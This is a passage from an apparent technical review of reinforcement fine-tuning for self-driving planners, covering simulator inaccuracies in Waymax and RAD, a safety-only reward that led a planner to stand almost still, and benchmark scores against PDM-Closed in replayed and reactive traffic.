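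Simulators can also get the car's motion and the camera images wrong. *PlannerRFT* replaced the vehicle controller in the Waymax simulator because the simulated car sometimes turned too little in sharp bends. *RAD* ends a simulated drive as soon as the planner strays too far from the human's path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. This prevents the planner from exploiting false images, but it also gives it no practice in recovering from large mistakes.

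Gaps in the reward cause similar problems even when the simulator is accurate. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only safety, not closeness to the human's path, their planner learned to stand almost still. It avoided collisions in 96 per cent of scenarios but scored 32 overall.

These errors also affect what a planner can learn about its forecast. In replayed traffic, the most accurate forecast ignores the ego plan. Zhang and colleagues used fixed predictions of other cars because they saw no improvement when the predictions changed as the ego path unfolded. However, they tested mostly in replayed traffic, where predictions that respond to the ego path offer no benefit. Their planner led PDM-Closed by four points in replayed traffic but fell slightly behind it in reactive traffic, scoring 91.1 to PDM-Closed's 91.6.
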